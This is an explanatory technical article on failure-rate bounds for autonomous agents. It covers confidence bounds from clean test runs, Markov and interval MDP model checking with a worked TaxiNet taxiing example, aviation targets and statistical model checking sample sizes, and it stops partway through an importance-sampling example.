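# Quantitative risk bounds for autonomous agents and how much to trust them

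## What a failure-rate bound says

A failure-rate bound is a stated upper limit on the probability or frequency of a defined failure. Regulators and engineers have long set such limits for aircraft equipment and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. People now claim similar limits for autonomous agents, which are machines and programs that choose their own actions, such as delivery robots, driverless cars, and language models that run commands on a computer.

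A failure-rate bound can be based on four kinds of evidence. The first is a calculation, in which an engineer describes the agent and its surroundings mathematically and has a program compute the probability of failure. The second is simulation, in which an engineer runs many trials and counts the failures. The third is calibration, which uses the sizes of recorded prediction errors to set a margin wide enough to cover the next error with a chosen probability. The fourth is operating experience, since a statistician can infer a limit on the failure rate of an agent already in service from the miles or hours it has accumulated.

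Calculation and simulation need an environment model, which is a mathematical description or simulator of everything the agent senses and acts on. Calibration and operating experience don't need one, but they assume that the environment will stay similar to the one that produced the data.

### One claim, taken apart

The claim "at 95% confidence, this robot leaves its lane on at most 1 trip in 1,000" combines a failure (leaving the lane), a unit of exposure (a trip), a number (at most 1 in 1,000), a confidence level (95%) and an environment, which is usually left unstated.

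Counting failures requires a definition of failure. For a lane-keeping robot, the definition has to specify whether one wheel over the line for a tenth of a second counts. If failure means only leaving the lane, a robot that stays in its lane and hits someone has not failed, so the bound does not limit injuries.

The unit here is the trip, and changing the unit changes the number a great deal. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), work through the conversion for a flight-control program. If the program fails on each input with probability p, receives K inputs per hour and runs for t hours, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). A program that handles ten inputs a second gets 360,000 of them in a ten-hour mission. A limit of one in a billion per mission is therefore equivalent to one in ten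 billion per hour, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The conversion holds only if p stays constant, and Butler and Finelli add that the problem gets harder if it does not. For some systems the natural unit is the demand, an occasion on which the system has to act. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, cite a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand for the protection system of a proposed British reactor. Converting that to failures per year requires knowing how often demands arise.

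A bound of 1 in 1,000 can still allow daily failures when robots make many trips. If 100 robots each make 20 trips a day, the fleet could leave its lanes twice a day and still be within the bound.

According to Butler and Finelli, a fixed program has a failure probability because its environment supplies a varying sequence of inputs, some of which trigger a flaw. The program itself does not wear out, and for any given input it is either right or wrong. The probability is therefore a property of the agent and its environment together, so the same robot running the same code may have a different failure rate on a different floor.

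If a tester runs 2,995 trips and sees no failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the robot's failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. If the true probability were higher, a clean record that long would occur less than 5% of the time, because 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is just under 0.05. The bound is the upper end of a confidence interval that runs from zero to 1 in 1,000. A confidence interval is a range calculated from data by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in a chosen share of repetitions, called the confidence level. For 99% confidence, the tester would need 4,603 clean trips.

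The sentence contains two probabilities. The bound itself is that at most 1 in 1,000 of many future trips will fail. The 95% means that if many test campaigns were run in the same way, at least 95% of them would yield a true bound. It is not the probability that this particular bound is true, so someone with good prior reasons to distrust the robot could accept the arithmetic and still doubt the bound.

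Both probabilities assume that the 2,995 trips were a fair sample of future trips, and neither accounts for the chance that somebody described the environment wrongly. Littlewood and Strigini treat a bound as a pair, a claim and a confidence in it. They argue that the confidence should also reflect doubts about the assumptions and the evidence, although the confidence testers normally compute does not.

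### Describing an environment

Many environment models are built from states. A state is everything the model records about the agent and its surroundings at one moment, such as a robot's position and whether a door is open. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the present state, regardless of how the robot reached it. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a Markov chain in which some steps are choices made by the agent or by a worst-case opponent.

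*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) describes a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square it can head east or southeast. If it heads east, it moves with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays where it is. Once a designer fixes what the robot does in every square, the Markov decision process (MDP) becomes a Markov chain, and questions about it have numerical answers. An analyst can also leave the choices open and compute the highest failure probability that any sequence of choices could produce.

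We can add a failure to their example by saying the robot fails if it is still on the same square after three attempts to go east. The probability of failure is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or about 1 in 16.

### Three ways to get the number wrong

An engineer who did not know the 0.4 might estimate the failure probability by experiment. Ten trials have a 52% chance of showing no failures, and an engineer who then reported a rate of zero would be badly wrong. This is sampling error, which comes from having too few observations. A confidence interval allows for it. At 95% confidence, ten trials without a failure justify only an upper bound of about 26%, which is correct but far above the true rate of 6.4%. More trials would lower the bound.

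Computation error can make the answer wrong even when the environment model is perfect. The usual method for MDPs, value iteration, starts by giving the target state the value 1 and every other state a provisional probability of zero. It then replaces each state's value with the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities (taking the best or worst choice where there is one), and repeats this until the values hardly change. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, give a five-state MDP where the true probability of reaching the target is 0.5. With a stopping tolerance of 0.05, the method halts at 0.42 because its last step changed the value by only 0.02. Each step at that point closes only a fifth of the remaining gap, so a small step doesn't show that the value is close to the true one. Because the method approaches the answer from below,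 it would report a 42% risk where the real one was 50% if the target state were a crash.

Rounding also causes errors. In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns (2021) tested three leading analysis programs on a small chain in which the probability to be checked was one half plus 10⁻¹⁸. All three, in at least some of their settings, wrongly reported that it was no more than one half. A difference of 10⁻¹⁸ has no practical importance by itself, but Hartmanns points out that in some systems a tiny difference in one place changes the overall result considerably.

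Of the three kinds of error, this one has the most developed remedy. Interval iteration refines a lower and an upper bound on the true value and stops when the two are close together. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) presents a version with a machine-checked proof of correctness that covers rounding and extends down to low-level code. In the paper's tests, this version was competitive in speed with existing tools.

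Model error is a difference between the environment model and the real environment that changes the failure probability. Suppose the floor is more slippery than the engineer believed, and the robot stays put with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. Then it fails all three attempts with probability 0.216, more than three times the calculated 0.064, even though the calculation contained no mistake. A simulator that also used 0.4 would not reveal the error, because a million runs would give an answer very close to 0.064, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes the true value. When fast, cheap computers made very extensive simulated testing feasible, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that once sample size is no longer the obstacle, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test set-up is trustworthy.

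The 0.4 could have been right when an engineer measured it in March and wrong after a cleaner polished the floor in April. This is distribution shift, a change between the conditions where data were collected and the conditions of use. Shift is a common cause of model error. It also undermines bounds that involve no explicit environment model, because tests run before the polishing are poor evidence about the polished floor.

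### Putting the doubt into the sum

It is possible to give the chance of a wrong environment model a rough place in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a calculated risk is really the probability of the event given that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Writing X for the event and A for "the argument is sound", the risk that matters is

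P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

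Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could just as well mean the risk is lower than calculated, but they argue that when the calculated figure is extremely small, practically any other value will be larger. They also think the correction matters little for risks that are already moderately high.

The robot's 1 in 1,000 is neither extremely small nor very high, so whether the correction matters depends on the numbers one assumes. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the environment model is wrong in an important way, and that the robot would then leave its lane on 1 trip in 20. The total is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, or about 1 trip in 170. If the engineer did ten times the work and tightened the bound to 1 in 10,000, the total would improve only to about 1 in 196.

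Nobody has a good figure for the 10%. Ord and colleagues use retractions of medical papers as one proxy, treating them as a lower limit on serious flaws. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny of the best ones. Comparing robots' predicted failure rates with their observed ones would be more useful evidence.

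### One in a thousand and one in a billion

Civil aviation has the best-known target of this kind, and people often quote it loosely. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the official wording. The rule it covers took effect in its present form on 26 September 2024, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). A catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which means an average probability per flight hour "on the order of" one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or lower. The limit applies to each such condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole, and a calculated value up to three times higher can still count as being on that order.

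The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave one per ten million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided by a hundred, which gave one per billion hours for each failure. The limit therefore depends on a rough guess about the number of possible failures. The FAA states that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It must also be impossible for any single failure to bring the aircraft down, regardless of that failure's calculated probability.

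On the same scale, a robot that fails on 1 in 1,000 hour-long trips is at the top of the band the FAA calls "probable". The FAA accepts failures in that band only when their effects are minor, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload. Its limit for catastrophic failures is a million times stricter. If the robot's trips last six minutes instead, the same failure rate per trip is 1 in 100 per hour, which is above the band.

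The two numbers also require different kinds of evidence. A small fleet can complete three thousand clean trips in a few weeks. For a system meant to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, Butler and Finelli calculate that a single test unit would take an expected ten billion hours, over a million years, to fail once. With 10,000 units running at the same time, the expected wait would still be 114 years. Manufacturers therefore calculate the aviation figure from component failure rates and assumptions about which failures are independent. The FAA asks them to justify those assumptions, and to add conservatism where they cannot validate an analysis that depends on them.

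Holding an autonomous agent to the aviation number has a further problem. The agent is software doing a pilot's or a driver's job, and aviation has no demonstrated one-in-a-billion figure for either software or pilots. When Littlewood and Strigini quoted the requirement in the early 1990s, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, they noted that it excluded software faults. For highly integrated electronics and software, the FAA's circular supplements the probability analysis with "development assurance", a discipline of checks on how engineers specify, build and verify a system. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to put numbers on pilots' errors.

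## Bounds calculated from a model

To calculate a failure-rate bound, engineers usually model the agent and its surroundings as a Markov chain or a Markov decision process (MDP). A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability, over all behaviours of the model, that a stated property holds. The calculation adds no sampling error because the program runs no trials, but the transition probabilities are usually estimated from data and can introduce sampling error.

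### From states to a probability

In a small example with invented numbers, a delivery robot in a corridor has four states: centred in its lane, drifting, out of the lane, and arrived. From the centre, it arrives with probability 0.9 and starts to drift with probability 0.1. Once drifting, it returns to the centre with probability 0.8 and leaves the lane with probability 0.2. The trip ends when the robot arrives or leaves the lane.

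The engineer then writes the failure in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The query P=?[F out] asks for the probability that the robot eventually (F) reaches the state "out". G means "always" and U means "until". A number attached to F limits the steps, so F≤20 covers only the first twenty. In their 2022 review, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example Pmax=?[¬hazard U goal], the highest probability with which a robot can reach its goal without entering a hazardous square on the way. To use the notation, the engineer has to settle details that ordinary language leaves open. For example, "the robot stays in its lane" could mean for twenty steps or for ever, and the two generally have different probabilities.

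To answer the query, the program sets up one equation per state. The probability of ending up out of the lane is 1 if the robot is already out and 0 if it has arrived. For any other state s, it is the average of the probabilities for the states that can follow, weighted by the transition probabilities:

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × x(s′)

With c for the centred state and d for the drifting state, this gives

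c = 0.1 × d
d = 0.8 × c + 0.2

The solution is d = 0.2 / 0.92, or about 0.217, and c is about 0.022, so roughly 1 trip in 46 ends outside the lane. The two equations cover every possible path, however many times the robot drifts and recovers before the trip ends.

### Choices and the worst case

Now let the floor sometimes be wet, and let a drifting robot on a wet floor recover with probability only 0.5. An engineer who has no idea how often the floor is wet can treat its condition as a choice and give that choice to a worst-case opponent, which turns the chain into an MDP. The equation for the drifting state becomes

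d = max(0.8 × c + 0.2, 0.5 × c + 0.5)

and c rises to 0.053, or about 1 trip in 19. That bound holds however often the floor is wet, provided that the 0.8 and the 0.5 are right. When the choices belong to the robot, the program looks for the minimum instead. It also returns the choices that achieve the minimum, and the engineer can use them as a controller.

Most tools solve such equations by value iteration, which here starts at zero and reaches 0.0525 after four rounds. The true value is 0.0526. Linear programming also works, but value iteration handles large problems better. A query with a step limit needs only one round per step, so the premature stopping that Hartmanns and Kaminski demonstrated cannot occur.

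PRISM is probably the most widely used checker, and Storm is another. Both can run out of memory or time, because each detail the engineer adds multiplies the number of states. A robot with 10,000 possible positions, 36 headings and 100 battery levels has 36 million states, and two such robots together have about 1.3 × 10¹⁵. Checkers can sometimes handle models much larger than the single robot's. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) cites a Bluetooth analysis that used Markov chains with more than 10 billion states. Programs manage this by storing repeated structure only once, which works for communication protocols because they are so regular, but a model of a street full of pedestrians has much less repetition.

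Another limit concerns agents that cannot see their true state, such as a robot with only a camera to locate itself. If the number of steps is unlimited, finding the best result that any controller could achieve with such partial information is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. This difficulty does not arise if the controller is fixed and reacts only to its latest reading, because the agent and its surroundings then form an ordinary Markov chain.

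### A taxiing aircraft

Boeing's experimental taxiing system has a controller of this kind. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading relative to that line. The controller steers by those two estimates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, defined as straying more than 8 metres from the line, and the probability that it turns more than 35 degrees away from the line. Later methods have addressed some of the gaps in this work, but its tables and code are public and small enough to follow by hand.

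Each picture has 360 × 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers, so there are too many possible pictures to list as states. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both the camera and the network in the description with error frequencies. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it produced each estimate for each true position and heading. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix, and most developers of image classifiers make one anyway. They sorted positions into five classes (centre, left, far left, right, far right) and headings into three. The frequencies for headings were as follows.

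| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The network misclassifies a straight heading as left about 30% of the time, and it recognises only about half of the right headings. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain why the network does better on left headings. For an aircraft on the centre line, the network estimates "centre" with probability 0.842, "right" with 0.148 and "left" with 0.010. Everything else in the chain is deterministic. Each pair of estimates leads to one action, and each action moves the aircraft to one known class of position and heading.

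The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, and ought to carry on. The controller will wrongly turn right if the network estimates "centre, heading left". It will also do so if the network estimates "left" for the position and either "straight" or "left" for the heading. The probability is

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.256 + 0.010 = 0.266.

The aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading right, and in this chain a second right turn breaks the 35-degree limit. The same mistaken estimates would cause it, but they are less likely from here. The network places an aircraft that is right of the line on the centre line with probability 0.339 and to the left of it with probability 0.001, so the probability of turning right again is

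0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.0368.

The product, 0.266 × 0.0368, is about 0.0098. A mirror-image route, with two wrong left turns, adds only about 5 in a million. The aircraft therefore has about a 1 in 100 chance of breaking the heading limit within two decisions.

Extending the same calculation to a third decision gives about 0.017 for the heading limit. The third decision is also the earliest at which the aircraft can leave the taxiway, and the probability that it has left by then is about 0.009. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to do this calculation for 29 decisions in the more complicated of the two versions that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed.

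That version includes a run-time guard, which checks the network's internal values and rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of images pass. If only the error frequencies for those images are used, the two-decision probability falls from 0.0098 to about 0.004. When an image fails, the system takes another, up to ten times, before it aborts. The chain gives every new image the same 82% chance of passing, so the calculated probability of aborting is tiny. But if low sun spoiled one image, it would probably spoil the next, and the aircraft would then abort much more often than calculated.

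### What the 0.0098 assumes

The error frequencies come from one set of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that these images are representative, that is, drawn independently from those the aircraft will encounter in use, with no distribution shift. They call relaxing them a challenging task for future research. The result is sensitive to these assumptions. If wet tarmac doubled just one frequency, that of mistaking a right heading for a left one, the two-decision probability would rise to about 0.019, but the checker would still calculate 0.0098 from the old table.

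The chain also draws an independent perception error at every step, but real causes of error, such as a shadow or a dirty lens, can last for many pictures. Suppose that in one case out of ten the network's first estimate carried over to the second decision. In those cases, the controller would repeat any wrong turn it made first. This would raise the probability of breaking the heading limit to about 0.047, nearly five times the calculated figure. The confusion matrices would not change, because they record how often errors occur but not their order.

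The calculation above also assumes that position errors and heading errors occur independently, which allows it to multiply 0.842 by 0.304. Glare might well distort both estimates at once. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a single confusion matrix for the pair would be more precise. Without those joint counts, it is hard to say whether the assumption makes the result too high or too low.

Other simplifications probably make the figure too high. For example, the chain treats any right turn by an aircraft already heading right as a breach of the 35-degree limit, however small its angle. The chain counts decisions instead of hours, so 0.0098 is not directly comparable with the FAA's hourly limits.

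### Confidence in the result

Even if every assumption held, the frequencies would be estimates from a finite number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used a second program, FACT, which takes the counts and computes confidence intervals for the final probability, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%.

That analysis has two limitations for anyone relying on it. First, it did not scale beyond N = 4 in the researchers' notation, which amounts to three decisions, within a two-hour time limit. Second, the researchers left out every transition that never appeared in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one, which happened in none of 2,101 images. An event absent from 2,101 images may still have a probability of up to about 0.0014 at 95% confidence. Including such transitions made the analysis much slower (141 seconds against 6 in one comparison), and for most of the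 queries it produced no result.

In the one case where the researchers could compare the two approaches, the intervals hardly differed. The hand calculation agrees, since replacing the zero in the table with a probability of 0.0014 raises the result only from 0.0098 to 0.0099. The omission has little effect here because a much more common error dominates the result. But in an argument for a failure probability of one in a billion, an unseen error with a possible frequency of 1 in 700 could outweigh everything else.

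FACT also had numerical problems with the very small probability of aborting. Its intervals should have widened steadily as the confidence level rose, but they did not, and Păsăreanu and colleagues suspected the optimisation software inside it. If they were right, the intervals were affected by computation error as well as the sampling error they were meant to express.

### Ranges in place of fixed probabilities

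Researchers now usually handle uncertain frequencies with an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie within a range. The worst-case opponent then makes the ordinary choices and also picks each probability from within its range.

If the corridor robot's probability of recovering from a drift on its dry floor were between 0.7 and 0.9, the opponent would pick 0.7, and the probability of leaving the lane would rise from 1 in 46 to about 1 in 31. When there are more than two possible next states, the program gives each its minimum probability and then shares out the rest, starting with the most dangerous state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this method as ordinary value iteration with one extra optimisation problem to solve in every round. Such problems are usually easy.

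Applying this method by hand to the taxiing aircraft, using the worst value in the 95% range for each error frequency, raises the two-decision probability from 0.0098 to roughly 0.013. (We can be less than 95% confident that all the ranges are right at once, so a proper analysis would use wider ones.) Sampling error is therefore a modest problem with this many images, but errors that persist from one image to the next could be a far bigger one.

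In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build an interval MDP directly from recorded pairs of true and estimated states. They use ordinary choices to deal with rounding. Two continuous positions sorted into the same class may lead to different classes at the next step, so the opponent decides which class follows. PRISM or Storm then finds the worst combination of choices and probabilities. The result guarantees, with a chosen confidence in the data, that the system is safe with at least the calculated probability. This guarantee applies to the environment that supplied the data, and they propose a separate test for use elsewhere. Their procedure creates ranges only for estimates that occur at least once in the data, so it has the same gap as the FACT analysis.

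Ranges alone do not solve another problem with classes. A confidence interval for a class describes the average error probability over the class, and the probability at one edge may be well outside it. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, studied this with a simulated car that had to brake for a parked one. An image-recognition network had to detect the parked car, which gets easier as the moving car gets closer. They collected 181,000 detection results at various distances and used them to build several environment models. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed 330 times.

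The environment model that used plain frequencies gave a range of safety probabilities that missed the true one at every width of distance class tested. Adding confidence intervals helped only when the classes were narrow. Cleaveland and colleagues then widened each interval by an estimate of how much the detection probability changes within its class, and the resulting range contained the true value at every width they tried. Wide classes need a lot of this widening, while narrow classes contain fewer images each and so have wider confidence intervals. The guarantee also depends on a fitted curve capturing how quickly detection improves with distance. The same simulator produced both the data and the 500 test drives, so the experiment provides no evidence about real roads.

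The usual algorithms also restrict how the ranges can relate to one another. They let the opponent choose the probabilities for each state independently of its choices elsewhere. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that this condition, known as rectangularity, allows a program to work state by state. Without it the problem is NP-hard in general, according to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), so no known method is efficient in all cases.

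Rectangularity tends to make the bound pessimistic. Fog may increase errors at every position and strong sun only at some, but the opponent can combine the worst frequency for each position even if no real weather produces that combination. The bound is still valid, though it may be too high to be useful. A more serious problem is that the bound doesn't account for probabilities outside the ranges. If a stuck estimate makes another error nearly certain after the first, the true probability of that error is close to 1, while the range for the taxiing aircraft might stop at 0.32. The checkers also generally require the possible transitions to be specified in advance. Cleaveland and colleagues note that the algorithms they rely on require each transition's probability to be either always zero or always positive, so the opponent cannot add or remove a transition.

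One of the TaxiNet researchers has since worked on errors that never occurred in the data. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) give every possible error, including the unseen ones, a frequency range with an upper limit above zero. The frequencies can vary within their ranges from one step to the next. While the agent is running, a filter called a shield uses these ranges to block actions it cannot show to be safe enough. In their two-state example, the agent initially puts the probability of being in the first state between 0.4 and 0.6. After one uncertain observation, the range becomes 0.54 to 0.87. If an action is safe only in the first state and the required probability is 0.6, the shield blocks it because the probability could be as low as 0.54.

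Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of shift. A new controller may change how often the agent visits each state, which does not matter here because their method estimates the error frequencies for each state separately. A new environment may change the error frequencies themselves, and the guarantee then holds only while they stay within the ranges. The method with the full guarantee was too slow for the largest of their four test problems. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger problems, but without that guarantee.

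In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) instead include camera images in the model, by training a small image generator to replace the camera. The generator's inputs are the vehicle's state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting. Their program then tries to prove that the vehicle stays safe under every combination of those conditions within set ranges. The conditions can take any values in their ranges at each step, including the same bad value every time, so the proof also covers persistent errors caused by these conditions. The result is a yes or no for each set of starting states, not a probability. For a braking car with a colour camera, the program reached an answer for over 80% of the starting states. For taxiing aircraft, the paper only tests how closely the generated images match held-out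 ones. The guarantee applies to a real vehicle only to the extent that the generator accurately reproduces the real camera's images.

### Current use

Most users of probabilistic model checking apply it to systems without a neural network. In their 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues sort about 400 application papers from PRISM's bibliography, on subjects ranging from randomised algorithms and communication protocols to pacemakers, satellites and football tactics. In safety-critical engineering, the method helps to check a design against the failure rates that technical standards allow. An early study, for example, checked two designs of an airbag system against the relevant standards and traced the causes of the violations. Such queries tend to be simple to write, but very low probabilities and large numbers of components can make them computationally demanding.

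In robotics, the survey finds a clear move from checking finished systems to generating controllers. One long-running project put mobile robots in offices and care homes, with a checker inside the control software that made new plans as the map of the building changed. Another group used the method to plan routes for underwater vehicles collecting data from seabed sensors, and in a real trial the plans did better than existing hand-designed ones. Such a plan can be useful even if the probabilities behind it are somewhat wrong, as long as they rank the options correctly, but a failure-rate bound needs the number itself to be right.

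## Bounds estimated from simulated runs

A street full of pedestrians has too many possible states for a probabilistic model checker to work through, but a computer can simulate individual drives down the street. Statistical model checking uses a sample of these runs to estimate the failure probability or test it against a limit. The program marks each run pass or fail and then discards it, so it needs little memory even when the number of states is enormous. However, the result has a sampling error.

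*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical run, in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle. At each step the simulator updates the car's distance and speed and randomly draws whether the camera's neural network detects the obstacle. The car can brake only if at least two of the last three images produced a detection. A run fails if the car comes within 5 metres of the obstacle. The chance of a detection depends on the distance and the most recent detections, so errors can persist from one image to the next. The chain for the taxiing aircraft did not allow this.

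Simulation is less convenient when the engineer leaves something unspecified, such as whether a floor is wet. A model checker can find the worst case across both possibilities, but a simulator has to pick one in every run. One workaround is to draw complete sets of choices at random, simulate each set many times and report the worst result. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues say this needs a great deal of data, and the sample may still miss the worst set.

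### How many runs

The simplest sample-size formula, which goes by the names of Chernoff, Hoeffding and Okamoto, is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With enough simulated runs, the observed failure frequency will be within ε of the true probability in at least a share 1 − δ of repetitions of the whole set of runs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that takes 18,445 runs. But a margin of 0.01 is too wide to check a limit of 1 in 1,000. The number of runs needed is proportional to 1/ε², so reducing the margin to 0.0001 would take about 184 million runs.

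The Okamoto formula sets one margin for every possible failure probability, so it requires more runs than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson interval depends on the number of failures observed. For a 95% interval, the upper end is the failure probability at which a count this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the probability at which a count this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calculates that this interval needs at most 9,701 runs for the same margin of 0.01, and recommends it over the Okamoto formula. The difference is larger when failures are uncommon. If the corridor robot left its lane in 22 of 1,000 simulated trips, the Clopper–Pearson interval would run from about 1.4% to 3.3%, while the Okamoto interval would run from zero to 6.5%.

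When no run fails, the 95% upper limit is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n this is close to 3/n (the rule of three), which is why a limit of 1 in 1,000 took 2,995 trips without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a tester who wants to allow for one failure and still reach that limit needs to plan for about 4,740 trips from the start.

Many programs use less reliable intervals by default. Budde and colleagues surveyed the available tools and found that when the user asks for a given precision, only 2 of 10 apply a method that guarantees the stated confidence level. The others usually apply the textbook interval, which is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, or a variant of it. When no failures occur, the textbook interval has zero width. If the true failure probability is 1 in 1,000 and each campaign has 1,000 runs, 37% of campaigns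 will have no failures, and the interval will then put the failure probability at exactly zero.

### When to stop

Suppose a developer restarts the count after every failure without changing the robot, and stops after reaching 2,995 clean trips. If the robot's true failure probability is just above 1 in 1,000, each start has about a 5% chance of reaching 2,995 clean trips. Twenty starts, which may take an afternoon in a simulator, have a 64% chance of producing at least one clean record.

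Running more simulations until the interval is narrow enough is a subtler version of the same mistake. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven methods that estimate an MDP's transition probabilities from samples and gather more data whenever the result is too imprecise. Six of them used the full error allowance again at every check, which invalidated their proofs. The paper replaces the intervals with confidence sequences, whose guarantee covers all the checks together. Its program needed, on average, a fiftieth of the samples used by the previous best.

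A tester with a fixed limit can use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (Ngo and Legay, 2016) explains how statistical model checkers apply it. The user sets two error rates, one for rejecting a good system and one for accepting a bad one, and an indifference region around the limit where either answer is acceptable. For a limit of 1 failure per 1,000 runs, the region might run from 0.5 to 1.5 failures per 1,000, with both error rates at 5%.

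After each run, the program divides the probability of the results so far if the true failure rate were 1.5 per 1,000 by their probability if it were 0.5 per 1,000. A failure multiplies this ratio by 3, and a clean run multiplies it by 0.9985/0.9995. The test accepts the robot when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19. With no failures, it accepts after 2,942 runs. Each failure adds about 1,100 runs to that, and three failures within about the first 350 runs lead to rejection. Acceptance supports a limit of 1.5 per 1,000 and not the original 1, because the guarantee does not cover robots with true rates in the indifference region, between 0.5 and 1.5 per 1,000.

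### One in a billion

By the rule of three, bounding the probability of failure at one in a billion per run takes about three billion runs without a failure. If each run lasts a second, that is 95 years on one computer or five weeks on a thousand. A fast simulator can complete that many runs, but a physical test programme cannot, as Butler and Finelli showed for flight software.

Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One is to fit a trend to the failures that occur while engineers are fixing bugs and extrapolate it to the finished program, but they concluded that such reliability growth models cannot remove the need for excessive testing. An old study of large IBM systems suggests why. It found that over 60% of the bugs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation (recounted in Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, *On the Need for a Statistical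 Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). If even one such bug had a catastrophic effect, it would exceed a limit of one in a billion per hour more than twentyfold, and any practical amount of testing would probably miss it.

The other way is to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions side by side. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both would fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli identify independence as the key assumption. Checking it directly would mean counting joint failures, which at the target rate takes as long as testing the whole system.

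Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reviewed a similar list, adding calculations from a system's structure and the argument that good engineering practice produces good software. They found a limit to what each can establish. Combining them raises the reliability an engineer can defend, but not to the levels regulators were asking for. A simple Bayesian calculation illustrates the gap. Someone who starts with no opinion about a failure rate (treating all rates as equally plausible) and sees t hours without a failure should still put the chance of a failure in the next t hours at one half.

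Simulation can produce many runs quickly, but no number of runs can answer some questions. If a robot operates without a time limit, even a tiny constant chance of failure per hour means that it will eventually fail. Kueffner and colleagues point out that finite samples cannot rule out an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability. To guarantee safety over unlimited operation, the engineer must know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability a possible transition can have. A bound stated per trip or per hour does not require this knowledge.

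### Making failures more common

Importance sampling makes failures frequent in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a robot falls off a loading dock if its wheels slip on three successive steps, and each slip has probability 0.01. The true probability of a fall is 0.01³, or one in a million. The tester simulates the slips with probability 0.5 instead, so that one run in eight ends in a fall. Since each slip is now 50 times too common, each fall counts as only

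(0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008

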